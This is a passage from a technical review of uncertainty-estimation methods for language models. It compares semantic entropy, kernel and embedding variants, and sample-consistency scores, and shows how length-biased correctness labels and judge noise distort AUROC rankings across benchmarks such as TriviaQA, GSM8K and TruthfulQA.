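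This kind of grouping is all or nothing. "In July 1789" and "in 1789" go into separate groups, just as "in 1789" and "in 1815" do. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, use degrees of similarity instead:

1. An entailment model compares every pair of replies in both directions. Its outputs become the strengths of links between the replies.
2. A formula for how heat spreads through a network converts the links into a similarity for each pair. Two replies can therefore be similar by way of a third.
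3. A program scales the table of similarities so that its diagonal adds up to one, and computes the entropy of its eigenvalues λᵢ:

KLE = −Σ λᵢ · ln λᵢ

Two replies with similarity s have eigenvalues (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If s is 0, the score is 0.69 nats, the same as semantic entropy for two equal groups. If s is 0.8, as it might be for the two versions of 1789, the score is 0.33, and if s is 1, it is zero. Nikitin and colleagues prove that semantic entropy is a special case of their measure. The user must choose how far the heat spreads. If it spreads too far, all linked replies look alike and the score is close to zero.

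Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, again sort replies into separate groups, but without the entailment model. They convert each reply, together with its question, into a vector that represents its meaning, and group vectors that lie close together. They try different numbers of groups, reject any result with a group that is too loose, and choose among the rest by how compact and well separated the groups are.

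The table gives their AUROC values for two older models, with Falcon-7B-Instruct before the slash and Llama-2-7B after it. SQuAD contains questions about Wikipedia passages, and BioASQ contains biomedical questions.

| Dataset | Plain entropy | Semantic entropy | Kernel Language Entropy | Embedding groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.750 / 0.751 | 0.791 / 0.784 | 0.771 / 0.775 | 0.796 / 0.801 |
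| SQuAD | 0.665 / 0.757 | 0.665 / 0.785 | 0.602 / 0.710 | 0.671 / 0.778 |
| Natural Questions | 0.671 / 0.750 | 0.716 / 0.775 | 0.712 / 0.780 | 0.733 / 0.785 |
| SVAMP | 0.732 / 0.841 | 0.698 / 0.878 | 0.706 / 0.867 | 0.694 / 0.868 |
| BioASQ | 0.655 / 0.819 | 0.831 / 0.852 | 0.785 / 0.818 | 0.834 / 0.858 |

Over these ten cases, plain entropy averages 0.739 and semantic entropy averages 0.778. The gain of 0.04 is less than half of what Farquhar and colleagues found, and it varies widely between cases. For Falcon, semantic entropy scored 0.18 higher than plain entropy on BioASQ but 0.03 lower on SVAMP.

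Kernel Language Entropy averages 0.753 and falls behind semantic entropy in eight of the ten cases. Nikitin and colleagues had reported that it gave the best results of any method over 60 combinations of model and dataset. The newer figures aren't conclusive, because they come from the developers of a competing method, who tested only the heat-kernel version, but they suggest that the advantage of graded similarity depends on the set-up.

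The embedding method's AUROC averages 0.782, only 0.004 above that of semantic entropy, and each single value has a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.04. Raveendran and colleagues also tuned two settings for each model and dataset to maximise the AUROC, and this could easily produce a gain of this size. The method's main benefit is that it needs no entailment model. As described, however, it forms a single group only if all the vectors are practically identical. Ten replies divided between "Paris" and "It's Paris" would therefore form at least two groups and get a score above zero, even though they all give the same answer.

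### Where grouping goes wrong

The two-way entailment test fails when one right answer contains more detail than another. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) measures this failure on NQ-Open questions. It samples 20 answers to each question, discards the wrong ones, and pairs the shortest right answer with the longest. In one pair, the short answer is "Charles Darwin" and the long one is a sentence that also gives the year he published *The Origin of Species*.

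Across 1,000 such pairs, the entailment model gave an average probability of 0.291 over both directions. The average would have been 0.5 if it had always accepted that the long answer entails the short one and always rejected the reverse, so it must often have rejected the valid direction too. These pairs are deliberately extreme, and the model should do better on typical ones. When Kuhn and colleagues checked ordinary short answers by hand, the entailment test was right more than 90% of the time.

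*Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives two more examples of failure, one where a reply is more general than the other and one where both replies describe the same process in a different order. Long replies have more places where all of these differences can occur. If ten correct answers each included a different extra fact, they would form ten groups and have an entropy of 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples.

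A looser test that required entailment in only one direction would create the opposite problem. It would group "Charles Darwin" with the long sentence, but it could also match the vague reply "a British naturalist" to both "Charles Darwin" and "Alfred Russel Wallace", although these two contradict each other. The groups would then depend on the order in which the program compares the replies.

No method of grouping replies seems clearly better than the others. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares several methods with a person's grouping of GPT-4o-mini replies. An entailment model, a prompted language model and a method based on embeddings all scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on measures where 1 is perfect agreement, and none was best on every measure.

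Written reasoning makes the choice of what to compare more important. Suppose a shirt costs $40 and a shop takes 25% off. A model replies four times:

- A quarter of 40 is 10, and 40 − 10 = 30.
- The customer pays 75%, and 0.75 · 40 = 30.
- Half of 40 is 20, half of that is 10, so the price is 30.
- A quarter of 40 is 10, so the price is 10.

If we extract the final answers, three replies give 30 and one gives 10, so the entropy is 0.56 nats. If we compare the full texts with a strict entailment test, each reply may form its own group, which would raise the entropy to 1.39 nats. Comparing embeddings could even group the first and last replies because they share a step, which would hide the only real disagreement.

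*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) puts the final answers into a standard form and groups only those. This works for numbers, names and option letters, but not for explanations or summaries, which have no short final answer to extract.

Nobody seems to have published a test that groups the same traces both by extracted answer and by whole text, then compares the AUROC. The indirect evidence favours comparing extracted answers. Consistency predicted correctness very well when Yang and colleagues compared extracted answers on GSM8K, but hardly better than chance in one case where Cheng and colleagues compared whole texts from a reasoning model on TriviaQA. The tasks also differed, with one in maths and the other in trivia, so the difference in results cannot be attributed to extraction alone.

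Foodeei, Fan and Jaggi (2025), in *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation*, show that outputs can become more varied without becoming worse. They had Llama-3.1-8B start its reply with each of several likely first tokens, instead of only the most likely one. This method tends to bring out step-by-step reasoning. The outputs had more varied meanings but lower plain entropy. On a set of 164 programming problems, the success rate within two attempts rose by 48.8%, although the programs looked less like the reference solutions.

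The result shows that neither variety between programs nor distance from a reference solution is a reliable sign of error. It doesn't show that each program was more likely to be right, because the method forces variety at the first token, and two different programs are more likely than two similar ones to include at least one that works.

### One set of answers, two accuracy figures

Wording also affects correctness labels. Cheng and colleagues labelled every answer twice, once by matching its text against the reference and once by comparing meanings. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, in percent, with direct answers and with the simplest reasoning prompt.

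| Dataset | Text: direct | Text: reasoning | Meaning: direct | Meaning: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 30.3 | 36.6 | 39.9 | 77.4 |
| PopQA | 30.3 | 35.1 | 48.6 | 65.3 |
| TriviaQA | 79.4 | 81.6 | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| News summaries | 22.1 | 23.3 | 91.8 | 91.1 |

On HaluEval, reasoning raised accuracy by 6 points when answers were graded by text matching and by 37 points when they were graded by meaning. Accuracy with reasoning was 36.6% by text matching and 77.4% by meaning, so the two grading rules must disagree on at least 40.8% of those answers. They disagree on more than two thirds of the summaries.

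Text matching may miss right answers in long replies, but the comparison of meanings may also respond to the form of a reply. On HaluEval, a reasoning prompt that splits the question into simpler ones gave 37.0% by text, almost the same as the simplest prompt, but only 38.9% by meaning. A third prompt gave 36.0% by text and 78.1% by meaning. It would be surprising if splitting the question really made the model half as accurate as it was with the other two prompts without lowering its accuracy by text. Only a person reading the answers could say which label is closer to the truth.

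The choice of correctness label also affects whether reasoning seems to harm uncertainty scores. With reasoning, perplexity became less predictive in most settings when labels were based on text, but in fewer than half when they were based on meaning.

### How length alone can produce a good AUROC

The most common way to label by word overlap is ROUGE-L, which researchers originally developed for judging summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that the reply and the reference share in the same order, allowing gaps. If this sequence has m words, the reply L words and the reference r words, then

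ROUGE-L (F1) = 2m / (L + r)

A common rule counts an answer as right if the value is at least 0.3. "Paris" gets 1 against the reference "Paris". "The capital of France is Paris" has six words and gets 2/7, or 0.29, and the long answer about Darwin has 14 words and gets 4/16, or 0.25, so the rule marks both wrong.

Now take forty invented answers to questions with one-word references, and use the number of words in the reply as the uncertainty score.

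| Number of answers | Words in the reply | In fact | Label from ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | right | right |
| 10 | 1 | wrong | wrong |
| 10 | 8 | right | wrong |
| 10 | 8 | wrong | wrong |

Half of the short answers and half of the long ones are right, so length is unrelated to correctness and its true AUROC is 0.5. ROUGE-L labels 10 answers as right and 30 as wrong, which makes 300 right-wrong pairs. Length orders 200 of them correctly and ties on the other 100, so its AUROC with these labels is (200 + 50) / 300 = 0.83.

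Any score that rises with length, such as one minus the sequence probability, gets some of this benefit. A score that falls with length gets a lower AUROC instead, which would be 0.17 in the example. The same labels can therefore raise or lower the AUROC of a worthless score, depending on how that score varies with length.

### Random and shared errors

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that such shared errors are worse than random ones. If the mistakes in the labels are unrelated to the score, their formula simplifies to

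measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) · (a + b − 1)

Here a is the share of "right" labels that are correct, and b is the share of "wrong" labels that are correct. Random labeling mistakes pull the AUROC of every uncertainty score towards 0.5 by the same factor, so with enough data the scores keep their ranking. If the mistakes are related to the uncertainty scores, the AUROCs change by different amounts, which can alter the ranking.

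Even random marking errors can greatly lower the measured AUROC when a model is usually right. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are right and a marker errs at random on 10% of them. It marks 180 answers as wrong, but 90 of those are right, so b, the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong, is only 0.5. The share of answers marked right that really are right, a, is 0.99. With these values, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.65.

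*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formula for the measured AUROC when the marker mislabels a fraction p of the answers: AUROC · (1 − 2p) + p. It would give 0.74 here, but it holds only when half of the answers are right. For strong models that get few answers wrong, a low AUROC may result as much from the marker's mistakes as from a poor uncertainty score.

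### Three audits of the labels

To see whether shared errors occur in practice, Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty scores on four question sets and four models with about 7 billion parameters each. They repeated the comparison with seven labelling rules, changing nothing else. Two baselines, the number of tokens and the number of characters in the reply, were competitive with real uncertainty scores when the labels came from word overlap or embedding similarity, but came last when the labels came from judge models.

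Four people also marked each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The judge models agreed with these people best, followed by a version of ROUGE-L that checks only whether the reply contains the whole reference and ignores the rest. This version removes the length bias, but a model could exploit it by listing several answers.

The second audit, *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), compares correctness labels from the standard ROUGE-L rule with labels from GPT-4o-mini on about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA. The table shows each score's average AUROC under both labels and its correlation with reply length. Like EigenScore, eRank measures the spread of the model's internal representations, and LogDet measures something similar for a single reply.

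| Score | Llama-3.1-8B: overlap | Judge | Mistral-7B: overlap | Judge | Correlation with length (Llama / Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.44 / 0.63 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 | 0.84 / −0.42 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 | 0.31 / −0.75 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 | 0.83 / 0.89 |
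| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.76 / 0.80 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 | −0.19 / 0.31 |

EigenScore and eRank rise strongly with length in both models, and overlap labels make both scores look better than they are. Perplexity fits this pattern less well. Its largest fall is for Mistral on NQ-Open, from 0.852 to 0.584. *The Illusion of Progress* reports this as a drop of 45.9%, which is the difference divided by the lower value. The drop is 31% when divided by the starting value.

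A further test repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without adding any information. With overlap labels, four repetitions raised the AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964. The longer text changed both the correctness labels and the uncertainty score.

In the audit's check, ROUGE-L's agreement with human markers was 0.14, compared with 0.72 for the judge. The 200 answers in that check overrepresent cases where the two rules conflict, so these figures don't describe ordinary answers. Over the full question sets, ROUGE-L agreed with the judge more closely than four other automatic measures did, including BLEU and BERTScore.

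The two audits disagree about whether length itself is a sign of error. In *The Illusion of Progress*, when the prompt contained five example answers, the average length of the sampled replies had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, even with judge labels. These figures were close to semantic entropy's 0.77 and 0.73. Santilli and colleagues found that length ranked last with judge labels.

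The two studies' results may differ because their prompts did. Santilli and colleagues asked for one brief but complete sentence, which leaves less room for length to vary. The other study asked for concise answers and counted refusals as errors, and a refusal is usually longer than a name or a date. Length could then predict errors even if the correctness labels were accurate. As with the length of reasoning traces, a new uncertainty score should at least predict correctness better than a word count does.

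Judge models also make errors, and the verdict can change with the judge, the prompt or a second run. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with a single judge, the standard deviation of a measured AUROC can reach 0.04, an uncertainty of about 0.08 either way. They propose computing the AUROC separately for several judges and averaging the results. Averaging over four judges roughly halves the standard deviation, and using more than about ten adds little.

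They also tested how much a researcher could raise a score's rank by choosing the most favourable labels. The table gives the share of question-answering tests in which a score ranked in the top three.

| Score | Labels from several judges | Most favourable labels |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56% | 67% |
| Sequence probability | 38% | 69% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
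| Least probable token | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Plain entropy | 0% | 19% |

With favourable correctness labels, perplexity could appear among the best scores more than three times as often, and plain entropy, otherwise never among the best, could appear there in almost one test in five. This does not show that anyone chose labels dishonestly, but Liang and colleagues find that papers often do not state their rule for correctness and that later papers compare results obtained under different rules.

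Some tasks avoid the problem because a program can check the answer exactly, for example by running tests on code. Ielanskyi and colleagues also used a task that asks for any text that meets certain conditions, such as a required length. Most judge models did badly on this task because they compared the text with a reference, and an equally valid text can have a completely different meaning.

### How much of the ranking survives

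The ranking of the six scores in *The Illusion of Progress* partly changes when judge labels replace overlap labels. The rank correlation between the average results under the two kinds of label is 0.49 for Llama and 0.77 for Mistral. With judge labels, EigenScore and eRank drop from the top, and semantic entropy moves to first, from third for Llama and from second for Mistral.

Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, still outperforms length-normalised entropy when a judge labels correctness, but the gap depends on how the model words its answers. Without example answers in the prompt, the gap is 0.14 for Llama and 0.08 for Mistral. With five short examples, it falls to 0.01 for Llama and 0.07 for Mistral, and perplexity slightly outperforms semantic entropy for Llama (0.78 against 0.77). Examples make the replies more uniform, so grouping has less variation in wording to remove.

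In tests by Ielanskyi and colleagues, semantic entropy ranked in the top three most often when its probabilities were length-normalised, and seldom otherwise. Yet they conclude from a wider set of tasks that length normalisation usually makes scores worse, so the best version for question answering may not be the best for other tasks.

With better correctness labels, semantic entropy is therefore one of the stronger scores for short factual answers, and scores that correlate with answer length lose much of their apparent lead. The results don't support a finer ranking, because many of the gaps between neighbouring methods are no larger than 0.02 or 0.03, and a lead of that size could disappear with a different judge or prompt.

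## Surveys of many methods across maths, truthfulness and factual benchmarks

Families of scores often differ from each other by much more than methods within a family do, and the differences depend on the benchmark. On maths problems, scores that compare sampled answers rank answers far better than token probabilities do. On TruthfulQA, scores computed from a model's outputs are seldom much better than guessing. Three surveys that test many scores on several datasets help explain these results.

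### The three surveys

The LM-Polygraph benchmark (Vashurin et al., 2025) measures PRR instead of AUROC, so its figures cannot go in the same table as those from the other two.

In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 uncertainty scores on TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems that unit tests can grade. Four small models (Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion) answered every set both directly and with a chain-of-thought prompt. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 answered only directly.

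Deg and EigV were the best scores overall. Both treat the samples as a network in which an entailment model sets the strength of each link. Deg is the average dissimilarity over all pairs, and EigV uses the network's eigenvalues to estimate how many separate meanings the samples contain. For the seven replies of Paris and three of Lyon, with links of strength 1 within each group and 0 between them, Deg is 1 − (49 + 9)/100 = 0.42 and EigV is 2.

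The table gives the average AUROC over the four small models. BSDetector combines consistency with the model's own assessment of its answer.

| Score | TriviaQA, direct | TriviaQA, reasoning | GSM8K, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| EigV | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Number of distinct meanings | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
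| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| BSDetector | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.87 |

The table omits direct answers to GSM8K because the small models got too few right for a dependable AUROC. Judging by the other measures that Ou and colleagues report, only about 2% to 7% were right. This low accuracy also affects their headline result for maths, a 33% improvement in ranking when the models reasoned. That figure averages AUROC with two measures that rise whenever a model gets more answers right, even if the uncertainty score is random. Qwen3-4B went from about 4% right to about 83% when it reasoned, so better maths accounts for much of the improvement.

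On TriviaQA, EigV did better on average with reasoning and perplexity did worse, as in the controlled experiments, but almost all of the difference comes from the two Qwen models. For Qwen3-4B, EigV rose from 0.76 to 0.88 and perplexity fell from 0.82 to 0.64. Neither score changed by more than 0.02 in the Llama models.

P(True) varied even more between models. For direct answers to TriviaQA, it reached 0.86 for Qwen3-4B, the best of all 16 scores, but only 0.49 for Llama 3.2 3B, which is no better than chance. The two models are close in size, so size alone does not determine how well P(True) works.

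Ecc, another score that uses the network of samples, probably ranks low in the full results because its sign was reversed. Its AUROC was about 0.2 on TriviaQA with reasoning for all four models. Reversing the sign would raise this to about 0.8, close to the average of 0.77 that another survey found. The four versions of CoT-UQ, which weights keywords in the reasoning by their importance, also did badly, with AUROCs of 0.41 to 0.57 on GSM8K. The cause is less obvious for CoT-UQ, because reversing the sign changes values near 0.5 very little.

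The other survey, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), covers 24 methods that need only a model's text. Wang and Zhang tested them on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, using 500 questions from each dataset. Nearly every prompt asked for reasoning. GPT-5.1 marked the open answers to TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA (whose questions refer to a supplied passage). TruthfulQA was multiple choice, and a program compared the chosen option with the right one.

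On the three open-answer sets, the eleven methods that compare samples performed almost equally well, with average AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.78. A single stated confidence scored 0.72, or 0.77 when the model had to list several candidate answers with probabilities that add up to 1 and an option for "none of the above". Averaging five such lists raised the AUROC to 0.83. Debates between several copies of a model, and methods that compare individual reasoning steps, were weaker.

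Combinations of stated confidence and consistency did best overall. One of them, DiNCo, also uses the model's confidence in rival answers. If a model is 90% confident in Paris and 80% confident in Lyon, the two answers cannot both be right, so DiNCo divides 0.9 by the sum of the two confidences and gets 0.53. It then averages this with the consistency. If 70% of the samples support Paris, the final score is 0.61.

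### One table across benchmarks

No single survey gives comparable figures for maths, trivia, TruthfulQA and a multiple-choice exam. The next table therefore combines figures from the two surveys with Cheng and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B with their simplest reasoning prompt. The survey figures are averages over four models. All three studies include SelfCheck, which checks an answer against other samples.

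| Study | Score | GSM8K | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ou and colleagues | Perplexity | 0.60 | 0.64 | – | – |
| Ou and colleagues | SelfCheck | 0.80 | 0.81 | – | – |
| Ou and colleagues | Stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.57 | – | – |
| Cheng and colleagues | Token probability | – | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.76* |
| Cheng and colleagues | SelfCheck | – | 0.78 | 0.58 | – |
| Cheng and colleagues | Stated confidence | – | 0.59 | 0.53 | – |
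| Wang and Zhang | SelfCheck | – | 0.78 | – | – |
| Wang and Zhang | Stated confidence | – | 0.74 | – | – |

A dash means there is no comparable figure. Readers can compare GSM8K with TriviaQA in the rows from Ou and colleagues, and TriviaQA with TruthfulQA in those from Cheng and colleagues, but not GSM8K with TruthfulQA, because different models answered them. The asterisk marks a value based on the probabilities of the option letters instead of perplexity, so it isn't comparable with the others in its row. On TriviaQA, SelfCheck's score hardly varies between studies, but stated confidence ranges from 0.57 to 0.74, probably because the models in the last study are much stronger.

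Even the comparable cells do not isolate the cause of a difference in AUROC. GSM8K and TriviaQA differ in subject, form of answer, length of reasoning and share of right answers, and any of these could alter an AUROC. With reasoning, for example, Qwen3-4B got about 83% of the maths problems right but only 45% of the trivia questions. The matched question triplets in *Why Don't You Know?* control for most of these differences, which no survey of ready-made benchmarks can do.

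A simplified case shows what consistency needs in order to work. Suppose the samples for each question either agree or scatter, with nothing in between. If a share w of wrong answers comes with scatter, and a share r of right answers does, then

AUROC = 0.5 + (w − r)/2

An AUROC of 0.80 means that scatter is 60 percentage points more common for wrong answers than for right ones. At 0.58, the difference is only 16 points. Real scores have more than two values, so these conversions are rough, but with them we can restate each explanation of a benchmark result as a claim about w and r, the rates of scatter among wrong and right answers.

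### Maths: exact answers and scattered mistakes

A maths problem usually has one right answer and many possible wrong ones. Suppose half of a model's traces are right, and the other half end in ten different wrong numbers, all equally common. The probability that two traces agree on the right number is 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25, and the probability that they agree on a wrong one is 0.5 · 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.025, so two traces that agree are ten times as likely to be right as wrong. On a yes-or-no question where half the traces are right, both probabilities are 0.25, so agreement doesn't indicate whether the answer is correct.

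The results fit this account fairly well. On GSM8K with reasoning, EigV had an AUROC of 0.88 for both Qwen models, 0.82 for the larger Llama and only 0.67 for the smaller Llama, which got about 6% of the problems right. If the smaller Llama seldom reaches the same result twice, its samples disagree even when its answer is right. In the formula, w and r are then both high. Agreement between traces is informative only once a model can solve a fair share of the problems.

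Semantic entropy seems to contradict the account. It also compares samples, yet it reached only 0.69 on GSM8K, while simply counting the distinct meanings reached 0.80. Grouping samples by meaning is unlikely to be the problem, since the count requires it too. But semantic entropy also uses the probability of each text, and after reasoning, most of that text is the reasoning trace. Semantic Density, which also uses text probabilities, had a similar problem, averaging 0.71. On TriviaQA with reasoning, semantic entropy scored less than 0.03 below the count. So for maths, it is probably better to use each answer's share of the samples, as the discrete form of semantic entropy does, than its computed probability.

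BSDetector had the highest AUROC on the maths benchmark GSM8K for all four models, up to 0.93. It ranks below EigV overall because it did poorly on trivia, where its AUROC fell to 0.53 for the larger Llama.

Programming problems show that exact labels aren't enough for an uncertainty score to predict correctness well. Unit tests grade the answers in HumanEval, but EigV scored between 0.45 and 0.60 with reasoning. The benchmark has only 164 problems, so each value has a standard deviation of about 0.03 to 0.05. Two correct programs can look different, and entailment models weren't designed to recognise that they do the same thing, so correct answers appear to scatter even if they would all pass the tests.

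### Trivia: scatter as a sign of ignorance

A model tends to repeat the same answer when it has learned a fact and to vary its answers when it has to guess. This makes w high and r low on TriviaQA, as long as most errors come from missing knowledge. Wang and Zhang's results suggest that this holds less well for stronger models. The table gives the accuracy and three AUROCs for TriviaQA, where "list" stands for stated confidence over several candidate answers.

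| Model | Right answers | SelfCheck | One list | Five lists averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48% | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 72% | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89% | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89% | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

SelfCheck predicts correct answers better for the Qwen models, and stated confidence does so for the other two. This may be because a strong model has learned most of the facts in TriviaQA, so a larger share of its errors are things it learned wrongly and repeats. Ou and colleagues found the same weakness in DeepSeek-V3, for which EigV reached only 0.57 on direct answers to TriviaQA. On the harder questions of HotpotQA, where DeepSeek-V3.2 got 56% right and GPT-5-mini 62%, SelfCheck rose to 0.83 and 0.79.

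Faulty labels are another possible reason for the low AUROC on TriviaQA. Each strong model made only about 55 errors on the 500 questions, so a few wrong marks or ambiguous questions could lower the AUROC noticeably. High accuracy doesn't fully explain the low scores, though, because SelfCheck still reached an AUROC of 0.82 on CoQA, where DeepSeek-V3.2 got 92% right. CoQA provides a passage containing the facts, so missing or wrong knowledge matters less there.

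Averaging five lists worked well for all four models. Averaging lowers the confidence in an answer when the samples disagree, and it can also reflect doubt that the model states even when every sample gives the same answer.

### TruthfulQA: repeated falsehoods and varied truths

TruthfulQA undermines consistency from both sides. A model may repeat the same misconception in every sample, so w falls. Many of its questions also accept several true replies. Asked what happens if you swallow chewing gum, a model could truthfully answer that nothing happens, that it passes through the body, or that the stomach cannot digest it fully. These replies differ in meaning, so r rises. The effects add up:

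| Wrong answers that scatter | Right answers that scatter | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | 1.00 |
| Half | None | 0.75 |
| All | Half | 0.75 |
| Half | Half | 0.50 |

The measured AUROCs are close to the last row. SelfCheck scores 0.58 in the table across benchmarks, and semantic entropy scores the same in *The Confidence Manifold*. Both are slightly above 0.5, so some errors on TruthfulQA must still be ordinary guesses that vary between samples. If models repeated every falsehood and varied some of their true answers, the AUROC would be below 0.5.

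The AUROC cannot show whether repeated falsehoods or varied truths do more harm, because it depends only on the difference between w and r. The multiple-choice version that Wang and Zhang used offers a way to separate them, because a model that picks from given options cannot vary its true answers much but can still pick the same misconception every time. They found that methods that use the known options had a clearer advantage in this format. A direct test would ask the same model the same questions in both formats and count how often its wrong answers agree.

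Token probability did no better than SelfCheck, at 0.53, and neither did stated confidence. A common misconception is likely text, so there is little reason to expect its tokens to have low probabilities. Probes of the hidden state did much better in *The Confidence Manifold*, though they may partly learn to recognise the kind of misconception found in TruthfulQA.

### Multiple choice: one letter and no wording

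The answer to a multiple-choice question is one letter, so the model's probability is not divided among different wordings. This should favour token probability, which did reach 0.76 on MMLU in the table above, even after reasoning. Vashurin and colleagues also found that sequence probability works best on the shortest outputs.

Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Inference*, measured the entropy of DeepSeek-V3.2's probabilities over the answer options on 12,032 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro. The entropy averaged 0.85 nats for right answers and 1.57 for wrong ones, out of a maximum of 2.30. The two averages are clearly separated, but they are not enough to calculate an AUROC, which depends on how much the two groups overlap. The chosen letter had an average probability of only 0.55 when it was right and 0.25 when it was wrong. That would be surprisingly low for a letter written after a full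 chain of thought, so the figures may be closer to those for direct answers.

Sun then had the model answer again, with an instruction to discard its earlier answer, whenever the entropy was above 0.8 nats or the top probability was below 0.6. This applied to 61% of the questions and raised accuracy from 60.7% to 84.0%. Asking every question again gave 84.4%, so a second attempt at the 4,685 confident answers would have added a net of only about 40 correct answers. Either few of the confident answers were wrong, or the model repeated its confident errors when it tried again. The totals are consistent with both explanations.

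### Errors that survive rephrasing

Researchers have to identify repeated errors before they can test whether detectors miss them. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) did this by asking Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five sampling settings. They called an error a semantic illusion if any variation produced the right answer, and a confabulation if none did and the model never expressed doubt. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for almost the opposite, an answer that changes with the random seed, so "correctable" and "persistent" are clearer names for the two kinds of error.

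Kim and colleagues labelled the errors twice, the second time with an added prompt that invited the model to say "I don't know". The table shows the share of each kind of error and how often seven uncertainty-based detectors missed it.

| | Persistent | Correctable | Doubt expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share, answers only | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Missed | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Share, "I don't know" invited | 4% | 64% | 32% |
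| Missed | 50% | 36% | 31% |

With answers only, the detectors missed persistent and correctable errors about equally often. This does not necessarily mean that stable errors are as easy to detect as unstable ones, because a persistent error need not be stable. A model that names a different wrong city under every paraphrase makes a persistent error, but its varied answers make the error easy to notice. Conversely, a model may answer "Lyon" ten times out of ten, with zero semantic entropy, and still make a correctable error because it switches to "Paris" when someone rephrases the question.

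Inviting the model to answer "I don't know" removes most of the cases in which it was guessing. The remaining 4% are errors that the model never retracts or expresses doubt about under any variation, and they come closest to firmly held false beliefs. The detectors missed half of them. This result points in the expected direction but is uncertain, because miss rates varied across the seven detectors (standard deviation of 25 to 34 percentage points). Miss rates also ignore false alarms, so a detector that flags every answer would have a miss rate of zero. These figures therefore cannot replace an AUROC.

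Detectors that use the network's internal state found persistent errors more often than correctable ones, while those that rely on expressions of doubt in the text did worst on persistent errors. This matches the results on TruthfulQA, where probes did better than any score computed from the outputs.

### Does consistency measure anything except itself?

Consistency may not measure correctness at all if a model can repeat a falsehood in every sample. The 2026 paper *Position* argues in its subtitle that uncertainty quantification in language models is "just unsupervised clustering". It argues that most current scores measure how well a model's outputs agree with one another, not whether they are true. It identifies three resulting problems: the scores depend heavily on their settings, researchers confuse stability with truth when evaluating them, and researchers have to test them against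 unstable proxies for the truth.

Each of these has some support. The choice between counting meanings and weighting them by probability changed the AUROC on GSM8K by more than 0.1. Correctness labels can change with the judge. Ou and colleagues confused stability with truth when they found that larger models had lower average uncertainty and higher accuracy, and concluded that larger models tend to be better calibrated. This doesn't follow, because a model can become more consistent faster than it becomes more accurate, which would make its calibration worse.

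A score that measures only agreement can still predict errors. If a question has one right answer and two replies disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. This inference needs no labels, only a way to tell that the replies really differ. This is why comparing samples works on GSM8K. The AUROCs there come from labelled answers, so they measure more than the model's agreement with itself.

Agreement has no such logical link to truth, and on TruthfulQA even disagreement proves little, because two different replies can both be true. How far to trust agreement therefore depends on how often a model repeats its errors on the kind of question being asked. Measuring this requires labelled answers to similar questions, which supports *Position*'s demand that researchers anchor their checks in objective truth.

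## Tests of methods that separate valid variety from error

When a question may have several right answers, no score computed from the model's answer distribution alone can separate valid variety from ignorance, as Tomov and colleagues proved. A correction must therefore use extra information. The methods tested so far use a judge, a second prompt, rewritten questions, a prediction of whether the question is ambiguous, or the form that the answer should take. (CoT-UQ and ChainUQ also add information, but it concerns the steps of the reasoning and not the number of valid answers.)

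### Judging the replies

Suppose three models each answer "Name a desert animal" ten times.

| Model | Replies | Semantic entropy | Share of adequate replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 camel, 3 fennec fox, 2 scorpion, 2 rattlesnake | 1.37 | 1.0 |
| B | 3 camel, 3 salmon, 2 gorilla, 2 squid | 1.37 | 0.3 |
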